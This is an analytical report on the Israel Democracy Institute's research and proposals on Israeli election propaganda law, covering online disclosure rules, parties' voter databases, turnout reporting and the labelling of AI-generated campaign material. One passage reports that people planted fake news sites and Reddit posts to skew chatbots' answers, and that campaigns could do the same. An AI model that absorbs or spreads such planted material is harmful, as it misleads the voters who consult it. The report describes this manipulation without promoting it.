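# The Israel Democracy Institute on deepfakes, generative AI and Israeli elections

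## Israel's 1959 election propaganda law and the online campaigns of 2019–2022

The Israel Democracy Institute (IDI) is a nonpartisan research institute in Jerusalem. Since 2015 its researchers have argued that Israel should rewrite the Elections (Modes of Propaganda) Law of 1959, which governs election campaigning, because much of the campaigning has moved to the internet and the law was slow to cover it. "Propaganda" is the law's ordinary word for campaigning, true or false. More recently the researchers have turned to deepfakes and generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from a prompt. Deepfakes are images, recordings or videos that software has made or altered so that they appear to document something that never happened. The main authors are Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, who heads the institute's programme on democracy in the information age; Guy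 Lurie, a lawyer and historian who wrote the early studies with her; and Rachel Aridor Hershkovitz, a legal scholar who works on privacy.

### What the law covers and who enforces it

Most of the Election Propaganda Law applies only in the 90 days before an election. Joubran and Raveh (2019), in *דיני התעמולה* ("The Laws of Propaganda"), call the law archaic. Salim Joubran ran the 2015 election under it. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed the law when the country had no television, and later amended it to cover public television in 1969, commercial channels in 1990 and opinion polls in 2002. The Central Elections Committee's *הוועדה הציבורית לבחינת חוק הבחירות (דרכי תעמולה), התשי"ט-1959* (2017), the final report of a public commission under the retired Supreme Court president Dorit Beinisch, reviews the rules one by one. The law limited the size of newspaper advertisements and the total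 number of inches for each contestant. It banned election propaganda on radio and television in the last 60 days, apart from the free slots it allotted to the parties. It also banned carrying torches and campaigning from boats and aircraft. Other rules are less dated, including the bans on spending public money on a campaign and on giving voters gifts.

Hardly any of the law dealt with the internet. It required advertisements to name the person behind them only in newspapers and on notice boards, so a party that signed its posters could run the same text unsigned on Facebook. The limits on newspapers applied to their print editions but not to their websites. When a committee chair disqualified a broadcast, the parties put it online, and the Beinisch Committee observed that the disqualification itself tended to make it go viral.

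The later disputes depend on sections 13, 17 and 17B. Section 13 forbids unfair interference with another contestant's propaganda. The Knesset's *חוק הבחירות (דרכי תעמולה) (תיקון מס' 3), תשכ"ט-1969* (1969), the amendment that brought in television, also made section 13 one of the few provisions that apply outside the 90 days. Section 17 makes a breach of any provision a criminal offence, but the Beinisch Committee found that prosecutors had filed almost no indictments over the years, or none. In practice, the law operates through section 17B, which allows the chair of the Central Elections Committee to issue a restraining order against unlawful propaganda.

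The Central Elections Committee consists of party representatives, and the outgoing coalition usually has a majority on it, as the Israel Democracy Institute noted in its June 2026 opinion on an elections bill, *הצעת חוק הבחירות לכנסת העשרים ושש (הוראות מיוחדות ותיקוני חקיקה), התשפ"ו-2026*. But the Supreme Court's justices choose one of their own as chair, and the chair rules alone on complaints about propaganda.

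Parties file petitions against each other under section 17B, but private citizens can and do file them too, above all Shachar Ben Meir, a lawyer who files in his own name. His petitions range from one against Likud, Benjamin Netanyahu's party, in 2019 to one against the national security minister in the Central Elections Committee's *בן מאיר נ' בן גביר* (2026). When Ben Meir tried to stop Likud's Facebook television channel, Justice Hanan Melcer, who chaired the committee for both 2019 elections, rejected the request outright and ordered him to pay 3,000 shekels, Israel National News reported.

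The chair's powers are limited in several ways. The chair acts on complaints, and most orders come after the offending material has gone out. The law also gave the chair no power to impose fines, which the Beinisch Committee wanted to add. Chairs have improvised, however. Harkov reported that the Central Elections Committee under Justice Elyakim Rubinstein ordered the Bayit Yehudi party to donate 10,000 shekels to a group for autistic children after it used soldiers in its advertisements. The chair also cannot enforce other statutes. Before the March 2020 election, a petitioner asked Justice Neal Hendel to stop Likud from using Elector, a campaign app whose data breach had exposed the details of more than six million voters. Hendel answered that he had no authority to enforce privacy law against parties, according to Mondaq's *The Israeli Central Elections Committee Cannot Enforce Privacy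 Laws Against Political Parties*.

### From the 2015 study to a blocked bill

The chairs had ruled both ways on whether the law applied to the internet. A 2001 ruling, *Shas v. Pines*, held that it did not. In January 2013 Rubinstein held that the duty to identify the publisher could extend to propaganda on Facebook. He wrote that he was departing from an earlier ruling and from his own first view because exempting the internet would make a mockery of the law. Practice changed little. Six years later, Likud's legal adviser said that nobody had demanded legislation or a treaty about the internet in the 2015 campaign.

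In April 2015, the IDI published a study by Lurie and Shwartz Altshuler that proposed reforms to the law of election propaganda, including a statutory principle of transparency. When Yoav Kish of Likud and Hilik Bar of Labor put some of its recommendations into a bill, the institute urged ministers to support it in a statement titled *Israeli Democracy Institute to Ministers*. The bill would have dropped the 60-day broadcasting ban and required internet advertisements to name their source. In the statement, Shwartz Altshuler complained that the law treated identical content differently depending on the medium, and the institute asked the Knesset to reduce the chair's discretion to censor propaganda broadcasts. In 2019, the institute asked for something that looks like the reverse. Its *Defending Israeli Elections Against the Digital Onslaught* proposes that the chair be able to issue binding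 orders "where no other statutory tools are available". The two requests are consistent if the new orders concern only who is speaking and not the message, but the 2019 wording does not limit them to that.

Meanwhile, the state had begun its own review on 8 July 2015, when President Reuven Rivlin and Joubran appointed the Beinisch Committee. Its chair, Beinisch, had called for a review of the broadcasting ban when she oversaw the 2006 election. Participants included the law professor Suzie Navot, the internet scholar Karine Nahon and, as an adviser, the former minister Ophir Pines-Paz, after whom the 2001 ruling is named. The committee held 24 meetings and published an interim report in September 2016 and a full report in 2017. The full report cites the IDI's study in its first footnote.

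The committee wanted fewer restrictions and stricter enforcement. It recommended ending the 60-day ban and applying the law's substantive rules in every medium. Every election advertisement, at any time of year, would have to name the person responsible for ordering it, including a reader's comment under a news article if a contestant had paid for it. Only a few offences would remain criminal, and the chair would impose fines for the rest. Fines would start at 1.5 per cent of a party's advance on state campaign funding, or, for other persons, at 50,000 shekels in a Knesset election. Anyone who defied the chair's order would be fined triple the basic amount.

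The committee wanted an explicit ban on racist propaganda and incitement to violence. It also considered banning propaganda that degrades a person, but decided that this would restrict political speech too much and left such cases to defamation law.

None of this became law before the next election. A bill to extend the disclosure duty to paid online content needed one more plenum vote when Likud held it up in committee. According to sources with direct knowledge cited in The Times of Israel's *Election judge bars anonymous internet ads despite Likud objection* (2019), Netanyahu had personally ordered the bill shelved. Melcer then proposed a voluntary accord under which the parties would treat anonymous paid campaigning online as a breach of the law. Every Knesset party except Likud accepted. Likud's legal adviser, Avi Halevy, agreed that the law needed amending, but wrote that only the Knesset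 could amend it and that there was no time for proper legislation before the election.

### Melcer's order of February 2019

*The (il)Legality of Interference in Elections under International Law* (Eisenstein Bar-On, 2019) recounts that at the start of January 2019 the head of the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, warned that a foreign country would try to interfere by cyber means in the election due on 9 April. A petition against anonymous online propaganda, *Ben Meir v. Likud*, had been before Melcer since December 2018. Shwartz Altshuler, the IDI's leading author on the subject, had co-signed it.

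Melcer granted it on 27 February, and it took effect on 1 March. Stoler (2019) describes the terms in *Israel Prohibits Anonymous Online Political Content Ahead of April Election*. Any post, comment or share that a party or candidate had paid for or solicited had to disclose this and give the party's name, address and contact details.

Melcer based the order on the 1959 law, which already prohibited anonymous election advertising. He read the prohibition as covering every platform, because voters need to know who is behind an advertisement whether it appears on a screen or a wall. He added that unsigned advertisements make foreign interference harder to counter, and said he was forced to act because the bill and the accord had both failed. He addressed the order to the parties, noting that Facebook and Twitter were "not a party to these elections".

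Likud objected that only the Knesset had the authority to make this change. *With Great Thanks To Mr. Putin*, a commentary posted the day after the ruling, welcomed the order as a reversal of *Shas v. Pines* and described it as criminalising anonymous campaigns on social media. That description shows why Likud's objection is serious. Section 17 makes every breach an offence, so a chair who reads a duty more widely also widens the criminal law, which is normally a legislature's job. However, Rubinstein had taken the same step in 2013, and the Beinisch Committee had approved of chairs extending their powers to new media, even as it asked the Knesset to put those powers into law. Likud was also blocking the Knesset's bill while invoking the Knesset's exclusive authority, which weakens its complaint a good deal but does not answer the constitutional point. Even Shwartz Altshuler, who called the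 decision dramatic, said that it filled a vacuum and did not replace legislation.

Melcer did not apply the whole law to the internet, either. In the Likud television case, he refused to apply the broadcasting restrictions to a Facebook channel, reasoning that they exist because broadcast time is scarce. His test seems to have been whether the reason for a rule still holds online, as it does for disclosure but not for rationing airtime.

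### The campaigns that followed

Israel held five Knesset elections between April 2019 and November 2022. In the IDI's analysis, the parties' methods of distributing messages were newer than the messages themselves. The parties used microtargeting, sending different messages to different voters based on their personal data (discussed at length in Shwartz Altshuler and Lurie 2021). They also used bots, or were accused of using them. Wismonsky, in *The Prohibition on the use of Bots During Elections*, describes a bot as a program or algorithm that performs a task; on social media, the word means an account run wholly or partly by software.

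The order's first hard case came within weeks. Days before the April vote, *Yedioth Ahronoth* and *The New York Times* published the findings of a report called "Big Bots", which described a network of fake accounts, many of them automated, spreading false information about the election. The rival Blue and White party petitioned against Likud. Israel National News reported that Melcer rejected the petition because, although anonymous propaganda was unlawful, nobody had proved that the accounts acted with Likud's guidance and knowledge. A duty to identify the source of propaganda is of little use when the source is well hidden, because the complainant must first establish who it is. Melcer had more success when the source was obvious. That year he barred Netanyahu from using a chatbot, which Harvard Law School's *Israeli Supreme Court justice on combatting propaganda in elections* mentions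 among his clashes with Likud.

Later complaints were similar. In the 2021 campaign, the Yamina party complained to the chair of the Central Elections Committee about sponsored links in the app of the newspaper *Haaretz*. The links were labelled "sponsored" and named Outbrain, the company that placed them, but Yamina wanted to know who had paid for them. The heading of the committee's *רשימת ימינה נ' אאוטבריין ישראל בע"מ* lists the third respondent as "Ploni", the Hebrew John Doe, represented by two lawyers. That March, a voter received two election polls by text message, the second after he had asked to be removed from the list. A journalist traced the messages to Likud, and the voter sued the party for 1,000 shekels, according to the Jerusalem Small Claims Court's *רוטנברג נ' הליכוד*.

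Haleva-Amir argues in *The Long and winding road* that parties generally shifted in these years from Facebook and Twitter to less visible channels, where they broke the law more blatantly because fewer people were watching. This is plausible, but a shift to less visible channels is hard to measure.

### Section 2A1

The Knesset finally legislated on 30 June 2022, in an act that dealt mostly with running the coming election under Covid-19. The bill had been public for one day. The act, *חוק הבחירות לכנסת העשרים וחמש (הוראות מיוחדות ותיקוני חקיקה), התשפ"ב-2022* (2022), repealed the ban on boats and aircraft and added section 2A1, titled "transparency in election propaganda".

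The section forbids anyone to publish an election advertisement without the name and contact details of the person responsible for ordering it. A printed advertisement must also name the printer. If the person who ordered an advertisement acted for a contestant or another body, the advertisement must identify that contestant or body.

Everything then depends on what an "election advertisement" is, and the definition has two alternative parts:

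- election propaganda by a contestant, by a body tied to a party or by a "body active in the election", or by anyone on their behalf;
- election propaganda that someone has published for payment, whoever they are.

Contestants include parties, lists, the individuals on those lists and candidates in local elections. With some changes, the section also covers party primaries. A "body active in the election", a term from the party financing law, is an outside group that campaigns without belonging to a party; groups with budgets below 100,000 shekels generally fall outside the definition. A candidate's post needs a name on it even if it is unpaid, and so does a volunteer's post made on the candidate's behalf. Private citizens must sign advertisements they buy, but not posts in which they simply say whom to vote for.

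Neither part mentions a medium, so the act settled by statute what Melcer had decided by interpretation. However, it left out the fines that the Beinisch Committee had proposed and did not address the problem of proof in the "Big Bots" case. Samet and Schlesinger (2023) still argue in *פיל בקופה של מחט* ("An Elephant Through the Eye of a Needle") that Israeli law has not adapted to the change in campaigning and needs a different paradigm.

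The Beinisch Committee had wanted the duty to apply all year round, but the Knesset left section 2A1 off the list of provisions that bind outside the campaign period. The duty therefore applied only in the 90 days before an election and on election day. At other times, a party could buy an unsigned advertisement without breaching it.

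## The institute's case for disclosure and limits on voter data

In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Two Knesset Bills Based on IDI Proposals Pass Preliminary Votes*, Shwartz Altshuler and Lurie welcomed a bill based on their work and asked for a "double-layer of transparency". They want voters to know when a message is campaign material rather than independent comment, and which person, campaign or country is behind it. They prefer this to having the state decide what is true in a campaign.

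In *Digital Campaign Advertising and the Threat to Elections*, Shwartz Altshuler and Lurie (2020) base this position on free choice, privacy and equality between contestants. Voters who know that a message is propaganda, and who is behind it, can discount it. A party that hides its name, or holds a much better database than its rivals, gains an advantage unrelated to its platform. The researchers add that campaigns have borrowed techniques designed for selling products, and that elections need stricter rules than commerce does.

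Disclosure does little for privacy, however, because a party can sign a message and still target it using information the voter never agreed to give. Half of the institute's programme therefore concerns data.

### How a party builds a file on a voter

A party's file on a voter starts with the voter roll. By law, the Interior Ministry gives every contesting party each voter's name, address, identity number, polling station and a parent's name, and no citizen can opt out. Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler (2026) write in *The Algorithmic Campaign* that campaign apps add telephone numbers, email addresses, family ties, language and links to social media accounts, with some of this data bought from brokers. The file also includes an estimate of how strongly the person supports the party and whether he or she intends to vote. Activists supply much of this information, because the app asks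 them to enter details about their friends and relatives.

The campaign then sorts people into five groups, which are its own voters, other parties' voters, supporters who stay at home, opponents who stay at home, and the undecided, and looks for those it can influence. It can also upload a list of known supporters to Meta, TikTok or Google, whose software finds other users with similar profiles. Staff test messages against each other and use the results to choose the next ones. Generative AI makes this cheaper because a campaign can produce a new text or video for each voter instead of choosing among a few prepared versions.

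The effect on votes is less clear. Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler acknowledge that some studies of psychologically tailored advertising found only moderate effects, though they consider the newer AI-based methods consistently effective. They also accept that tailoring makes no dramatic difference to any one person, but argue that moving a few thousand voters out of 100,000 could decide a close election. However, that is a shift of several per cent, which is not a small effect, and rival campaigns using the same tools would partly cancel each other out. The Jerusalem Post (2019), in an editorial that otherwise sided with the institute, saw nothing wrong with microtargeting as such and wanted to ban only anonymous and deceptive methods.

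The privacy argument does not depend on whether campaigns can use voter data to persuade people, as the Elector case shows. Likud, Shas and Yisrael Beiteinu used the Elector app before the March 2020 election. In its videos, Likud invited supporters to text a number to receive a link and a password. According to the petition that reached Justice Hendel, anyone who did so could look up any voter in the country.

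The file that leaked from the system in February 2020 later appeared on the dark web. It contained the roll, telephone numbers and, for some people, medical details, political opinions and their level of support for the party. About a week later, two more security failures exposed everything that Likud and Yisrael Beiteinu had uploaded, and the app's source code. Some entries advised activists on how to influence a particular person, and one described a voter as easy to squeeze, like a ketchup bottle.

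The Privacy Protection Authority, the state's privacy regulator, published its findings 11 months later. Each user could run 50 searches matching personal contacts against the roll, then add information about them. The app told users to enter only people who had consented, but activists did not comply. The authority found that both parties and the company had broken privacy law, but it fined only the company because it lacked the power to impose fines for most of the breaches. Two civil suits ended in confidential settlements.

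### The five reforms of 2020

Shwartz Altshuler and Lurie's paper came out in December 2020, between the leak and those findings. Its first proposal is to add a clause to the Election Propaganda Law stating the law's purposes, including the protection of privacy. The law dates from 1959, but privacy became a constitutional right only in 1992, a mismatch Hendel pointed out in the Elector case. A purpose clause helps a judge interpret a doubtful provision, as Melcer did when he extended the disclosure duty in 2019. It would not have helped Hendel much, because the power he needed was missing rather than unclear.

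The disclosure reform would require advertisers to identify themselves and to mark their content as political propaganda in every medium. It would cover candidates, parties and outside organisations. In 2021, the label "sponsored" on links in the *Haaretz* app did not tell readers that the links were election propaganda, and Yamina had to petition the chair to find out who had bought them. Under the reform, that petition would have been unnecessary. Section 2A1 later made it a legal duty to name the source.

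A duty this wide can burden ordinary speakers. An "outside organisation" may be a handful of volunteers, and a civil servant or a member of a close-knit religious community may have good reason to criticise a party anonymously. In 2022 the Knesset avoided much of this burden by exempting private citizens' unpaid posts and most small groups. As a result, a network of unpaid accounts can stay anonymous unless somebody proves that it works for a contestant.

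The third reform, on personal data, is the most detailed. It would:

- limit the use of the voter roll and the processing of sensitive information;
- outlaw digital fraud and digital efforts to suppress turnout;
- require a privacy impact assessment, a written study of the risks, when data is processed for an election;
- let the committee chair issue restraining orders over direct mailings and the management of databases.

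Before the April 2019 election, Likud ran a chatbot on Netanyahu's Facebook page that held what looked like personal conversations with voters and graded them by their support for the party. Facebook found that the bot broke its rules and told Likud to stop. Before the September election, the bot asked supporters to phone other people and report how they leaned. Nobody told the callers to explain that Likud was storing the answers. Melcer barred Netanyahu from using a chatbot that year, but election law had no rule about the data, and Likud kept what the bot had gathered in the April campaign. Under the reform, Likud would have had to assess the risks before it began, and the chair could have issued an order about the database itself.

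The fourth reform also concerns the chair's powers. Section 17B covers only the statutes it lists, and Hendel turned down the Elector petition because privacy law is not among them. The High Court of Justice (the Supreme Court when it hears petitions against public bodies) dismissed a challenge to his decision and pointed the petitioners to a civil suit. Shwartz Altshuler and Lurie would let the chair restrain propaganda that breaks other statutes, but only in exceptional cases that severely harm free and fair elections. Hendel could then have considered the privacy claims if he had treated the app as propaganda and not just as a tool for sending it.

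This proposal fits poorly with the institute's starting point. "Other statutes" would include defamation law, which often requires a judge to decide whether a statement is true. The Beinisch Committee had deliberately left degrading propaganda to defamation law, outside the chair's control. The restriction to exceptional cases reduces the danger, but the chair alone would decide what counts as exceptional, in the middle of a campaign.

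The last proposed reform is a fuller set of rules on how candidates protect the data they hold. Israel had issued data security regulations in 2017, before the Elector case, and the parties had a warning in September 2019, when a database that classified voters by political leaning leaked online. But no penalty reached the parties, and stricter rules would have changed little without one.

### Bots, the covenant and the bill

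All five reforms work best against people who can be identified and located, which makes bots a harder target. Before the April 2019 election, Shwartz Altshuler said that two parties were using a network of Saudi-based bots to influence public opinion. With no legislation in sight, she wrote a covenant in which the parties would pledge to avoid online manipulation and be more transparent. It seems to have been the basis of the accord that Melcer promoted. Likud "didn't want to hear about it," she told The Jerusalem Post. The newspaper thought it reasonable of Likud to insist on a full legislative process, but wrote that the party's refusal to be transparent in the meantime raised suspicions.

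A covenant makes it possible to shame a party that signs and then cheats, but it provides no leverage over a party that doesn't sign, let alone a foreign operator. The 2020 proposal to outlaw digital fraud would add legal force, but someone would still have to link the accounts to a person subject to an Israeli order. The "Big Bots" petition failed because of this problem of proof. Members of the Knesset addressed bots and coordinated activity again in private bills in 2026.

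The bill that Shwartz Altshuler and Lurie welcomed was meant to put their transparency rules into law. The institute's press release on the bill's preliminary vote is undated. A private member's bill needs three more votes after that one, and the Knesset did not enact a general disclosure duty until it passed section 2A1 in 2022. The proposed limits on voter data made less progress. In March 2026, Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler wrote that Israeli propaganda law still did not address which personal information a campaign may use, or whether some techniques are too manipulative to allow.

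### The March 2026 recommendations

By then, the institute was relying less on a new election law. Amendment 13 to the Privacy Protection Law had taken effect in August 2025, and Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler explained what it requires of parties and app companies. They addressed their recommendations to the Privacy Protection Authority, the committee chair and the parties. They also drew up a questionnaire that parties can use to check their own compliance. The aim was to find problems before a campaign begins, because attempts to deal with them during earlier campaigns had failed.

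Amendment 13 also makes the chair responsible for deciding whether the authority may take enforcement action against a party during an election period, weighing the risk to privacy against the party's ability to compete. The two researchers see this as a sign that the legislature wanted the chair to deal with questions that fall between privacy law and election law, the kind Hendel had felt unable to address.

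Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler also propose new readings of existing offences. The Knesset Elections Law forbids inducing people to vote or abstain through curses, excommunication, vows or amulets. They would interpret this ban to also cover emotional manipulation based on sensitive personal data, which they think can influence a voter more than a curse. They may be right about its influence, but most campaigning appeals to emotion, and a criminal court would be reluctant to stretch such a specific list that far.

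### Who has voted: the dispute of 2026

The most valuable information in a party's database is who has voted, which it collects on election day. For years, party observers and party members of polling station committees have reported this, at first by pen and telephone and now through apps. The party compares the names with its list of supporters and then calls, messages or visits those who have not yet voted. It does not learn how anyone voted. Melcer, Hendel and Justice Isaac Amit, who chaired the committee in 2022, all left open whether ballot secrecy covers the fact of having voted. Hendel and Amit called for a public commission on the subject, but nobody set one up.

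Shachar Ben Meir raised the question again in January 2026, and Tel Aviv University's privacy clinic joined him. In a position paper that June, Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler considered three legal routes. One was based on lack of authority, since polling station officials perform a public function and may do only what the law permits. The law has them cross out names to prevent double voting, not to help parties.

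Another was ballot secrecy, though the two researchers had doubts about it. They compared nine jurisdictions, three of them American states. None had an arrangement for polling station committees to continuously send parties data identifying who had voted, but five gave access to individual voting histories after the election. In France, any voter can inspect the signed lists for ten days.

They preferred a third option, regulating how parties use the information. The chair and the Privacy Protection Authority would issue guidelines on when its use amounts to interference with the election. The tests would include whether a message is true, whether its stated source is authentic, whether it encourages or suppresses voting, and whether the sender has combined turnout records with other sensitive data. Under the first test, an official would again have to judge truth. That is easier to defend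 here than in political argument, since a claim that a polling station has closed is simple to check.

Justice Noam Sohlberg, who chaired the committee for the 2026 election, went further on 4 August and prohibited the reports, however the representatives sent them. According to The Yeshiva World's *MAJOR BLOW TO CHAREIDI PARTIES*, he reasoned that whether a person has voted is private information, that party representatives see it only because of their official role, and that no law authorises them to pass it on for campaign purposes. He added that he was applying the existing law, not saying what it should be, and called on lawmakers to re-examine it.

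Likud, Shas and United Torah Judaism had defended the practice. Likud argued that the practice had operated openly for several elections, that parties had already planned their campaigns around it, and that general turnout figures could not replace names. Bringing supporters to the polls is also a legitimate aim, and arguably a public good. At a High Court hearing on 2 September, Likud's lawyer, Ilan Bombach, said of the ban, "This destroys its election." Asked why it would hurt Likud more than others, he answered that the party had spent years building a large voter database and software around the reports, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Elections Committee to review voter reporting ban after High Court ruling*. Justice Khaled Kabub wondered whether the law should depend on which party had the oldest voter registry. Bombach's answer supported the institute's point about equality between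 contestants.

The judges doubted that Sohlberg could impose the ban alone. They avoided ruling on this by having the full committee reconsider the ban from scratch, treating his decision as a legal opinion.

Two days later, Shwartz Altshuler wrote an opinion for the committee's members in which she abandoned the June preference for guidelines and supported the ban. She argued that a campaign can use turnout reports to learn when a voter is at the polling station, whom it can stop pursuing, and whether its last message worked. In one of her scenarios, a man behind the voting screen receives a message in which a party leader's faked voice says the leader has withdrawn, and the man votes before the denial appears. In another, software identifies 6,000 likely opponents who have not yet voted. It shows a different discouraging message to each of three groups of 1,500 people, leaves the remaining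 1,500 alone, and determines within half an hour which message kept people at home. She wrote that guidelines would come too late, because there was no time to draft them properly and no order can restore a lost vote.

Shwartz Altshuler's scenarios are invented, but she supports them with app companies' marketing videos and with commercial campaigns, such as Uber's in Brazil, that changed advertisements in real time. These examples make the technology credible, but they do not show that an Israeli party has used turnout reports to suppress votes. She also concedes that campaigns could send the same messages without the reports, though less precisely. Her point about timing is more persuasive, because a voter can turn back from a polling station before anyone can obtain a restraining order.

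The committee was not persuaded. On 6 September it voted 19 to 11, with three abstentions, to allow the reports, approving a proposal that Bombach presented. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Election panel rules Israeli parties can track who has voted*, parties could use the data only to encourage turnout, could not record the time of a vote, and had to destroy the data themselves after the election. It remained unclear whether they could share it with the companies that run their apps, and the Elector leak had begun with such a company. As the vote showed, every proposal to limit voter data faces the difficulty that parties must approve limits on themselves. Party representatives decided the matter on the committee, and party politicians in the Knesset would have to vote for any new statute.

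On 17 September, the High Court unanimously overturned the committee's decision. Justice Yael Willner held that the practice had no legal authority and harmed voters' privacy, Israel National News reported. These were essentially Sohlberg's grounds, and they did not depend on Shwartz Altshuler's scenarios.

Likud then asked whether its representatives could send running totals without names. The state and Likud said that the committee's acting director-general, Dean Livne, agreed on 14 October with Sohlberg's approval. On 22 October, five days before the election, the High Court barred that too, by two votes to one, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Court rules party observers cannot send real-time voter data during elections*. The parties would have to rely on the committee's own turnout figures, which it was to publish for each ordinary polling station at least four times on election day.

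## The institute's proposals on AI-generated election material, and whether labels protect voters

Generative AI makes personal campaign messages cheaper and also expands what campaigns can do with them. In the institute's June 2026 opinion on the elections bill, Lurie, Shwartz Altshuler and two colleagues write that a campaign can now fit a message to one voter's psychology, way of talking, and the setting in which they see it. The message can also change as the voter responds, as in an unscripted conversation, and it can look as human as anything a person made.

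Shwartz Altshuler told Jewish Insider (*Experts raise red flags over AI's potential to disrupt Israel's next election*, 2025) that social networks fail to detect coordinated accounts when each one posts a slightly different version of the same content. A network like the one described in the "Big Bots" report would be harder to find if its accounts did this, and even harder to trace to a party.

She is also worried about chatbots. Many Israelis consult them for facts, opinions and emotional support, and she expects people to ask them whether to vote and for whom. A campaign could try to influence the answers by planting material where the models will pick it up. She said that people had already set up fake news sites and posted on Reddit to make chatbots give users abroad more pro-Israel answers.

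Shwartz Altshuler's last concern is the "liar's dividend", a term that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined for the benefit a politician gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. She points out in *Israel's first AI-era elections will put democracy to the test* that the possibility of fabrication is enough for a politician to gain this benefit.

Yuval Dror, a former dean of media studies, had different priorities from hers. He told Jewish Insider that people usually recognise AI video and that it would mainly save campaigns money. He was more concerned about text, which is harder to detect and which campaigns can use to fake a grassroots movement.

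Labels on campaign material address only some of the risks that AI poses to elections. The institute's researchers accept that the manipulation of chatbots, the automation of persuasion and the exploitation of sensitive data need separate rules.

### A ban, then a label

Early in 2026, Likud's official social media accounts posted a fabricated image of two former prime ministers, Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid, beside a photo of members of Israel's Arab parties. According to S. Horowitz's *Deepfake and Election Campaign Law*, the image gave the false impression that the two had agreed to cooperate with those parties. It spread to WhatsApp and Telegram groups within minutes.

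Shwartz Altshuler responded in the Israel Democracy Institute article *The Fabricated Bennett/Lapid Image and the New Age of Election Propaganda*. It is undated, but she wrote it in the week the image appeared. That was probably in January or early February 2026, because she doesn't mention the committee chair's decisions of 29 January and 12 February on petitions by Bennett's party against Likud.

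She wanted a rule against publishing any AI-generated material that portrays political rivals, because she considered it unfair interference under section 13 of the Election Propaganda Law. The rule would still let politicians generate false versions of themselves, though she found that deeply problematic too. She doubted that the Knesset could pass a labelling law in time, and she did not trust the platforms to label content on their own. She cited studies in which fewer than a third of AI-generated images and videos on five large platforms carried a proper label.

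The June opinion calls for marking instead of such a ban, and argues that marking neither forbids the use of AI nor restricts what a party may say. The two positions are compatible if the ban is treated as a stopgap for a campaign without legislation, which is how she introduced it. But she also wrote that AI depictions of rivals "must be completely prohibited", which is an objection to the material itself that would apply even if the Knesset legislated.

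The ban would spare the chair from deciding whether an image is true or whether anyone believed it, and a party could not escape it by adding small print. But the ban is very wide, and would prohibit even an obvious caricature of a rival if software drew it, while a cartoonist could publish the same drawing made by hand. As with Melcer's 2019 order, the chair would be widening the criminal law by interpretation, this time to cover a whole class of political satire. Requiring a label would be much closer to the institute's usual preference for disclosure.

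In the article, however, Shwartz Altshuler made a good objection to labels. A viewer who reads that an image was "created using artificial intelligence" still does not know whether the background or the people are fake. A voter who saw such a notice on Likud's image would not know whether Bennett had ever stood beside those politicians.

In January, Shapira and Lurie (2026) recommended in *Safeguarding the Integrity of the 26th Knesset Elections* that the Knesset consider legislation on AI in campaigning. But they opposed changes to election procedure before the coming vote unless the changes were necessary and had broad agreement. When a bill came before the Knesset in June, the institute said it was legitimate to pass it so close to the election. Its researchers understood that the Central Elections Committee's professional staff supported the bill, and they thought it would not harm equality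 between contestants. According to Israel National News, the committee had initiated the law.

### The bill's draft and the institute's text

The bill's draft required anyone who published election propaganda to attach a disclosure that the content was created or edited by "digital means" if it met two conditions. First, it had to have been created by digital means or materially changed by them. Second, it had to show or voice a figure, place, event, document or other object that might appear to have been recorded in reality.

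The institute supported the duty but called the wording too broad and too vague to enforce. Its own text forbids anyone to publish an election advertisement without a clear and prominent mark if:

- an AI system created the content or materially altered it; and
- a reasonable person might assume that no AI system had done so.

A private bill by the Knesset member Eitan Ginzburg has an AI clause in nearly the same words.

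**Who must label.** The 1959 law does not define "election propaganda", so the chair would have to decide case by case what counts. The draft did not define "publisher" either, so it could have covered newspapers, volunteers and people who innocently share a video, while missing the candidate who ordered it. The institute therefore used the term "election advertisement" from section 2A1, which covers contestants, connected bodies and anyone's paid propaganda. Under that definition, a private citizen who makes a deepfake and posts it unpaid has no duty to mark it, and a foreign network has none unless someone can show payment or a link to a contestant.

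The draft bill defined digital means as software, including AI, that can create, edit, change or translate content. The institute objected that this would include a document typed in Word. It proposed a definition of an AI system, based on the OECD's, that depends on whether the system works with some autonomy and adapts. This would exclude ordinary software from the law, along with any fakes made with it. Someone can use an image editor to put Bennett next to anybody without AI. S. Horowitz describes Likud's image as a photomontage or AI-generated content. If it was a photomontage made without AI, the draft bill would have covered it, but the institute's text would not.

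Both versions apply only to material changes. The researchers would exempt spelling corrections, translation, sharpening, lighting adjustments and the removal of background noise. They would require a mark when AI replaces a face or a voice, adds a person or an event, or changes what somebody said. They drew on the European Union's AI Act and a 2024 California law about political advertisements. They count about 30 American states with disclosure laws for election deepfakes.

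The draft covered only depictions that voters see or hear, which left out text. The institute saw no reason to exclude text, or even computer code, since AI can produce an election advertisement in any form. Dror's concern about undetectable text supports including text. But readers generally assume that a person wrote a candidate's post, so under the reasonable-person test a party would have to mark almost any post that AI had drafted. Campaigns that write mostly with AI would have to mark most of what they publish, and voters would soon stop noticing the labels. The institute's proposed text goes well beyond its researchers' own summary, which says that the law should focus on content that could mislead, especially images and sound that seem like real recordings.

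The draft only prohibited technical barriers that would stop software from reading the disclosure. The institute wanted a mark that software can detect and that others cannot easily remove, as far as technology allows. The metadata stored with the file would identify the content as AI-made and record the tool, date and time. This would help investigators and platforms more than voters, and would be less useful for videos forwarded through apps that strip metadata.

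Four items in a party's campaign show where the two versions differ.

| Item | The bill's draft | The institute's text |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's face swapped into a video | Needs a mark if it could pass for a real recording | Needs a mark if AI made the swap and a reasonable person could be fooled |
| A speech cleaned of background noise | No mark, because the content is materially the same | No mark, for the same reason |
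| A song with AI voices and no visible singers | Probably no mark, because it depicts no figure, place, event or object | Needs a mark if a reasonable listener could take the voices for human |
| A typed document | No mark for an ordinary leaflet; a mark if it imitates a real document | No mark if a person wrote it; a mark if AI wrote it and it could pass for human work |

The institute's complaint about Word files was overstated, because the draft applied only to material that met both of its conditions. An ordinary leaflet would have met the first but not the second. A forged letter from a rival's office would have met both. Under the institute's text, the forger could publish that letter unmarked as long as no AI was involved, and the victim would have to rely on other laws.

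In the noise example, if the software removed the audience's booing along with the hum of the air conditioning, the party would have changed what the recording conveys about the speech. The chair could then reasonably require a mark under either version.

### What a label would look like

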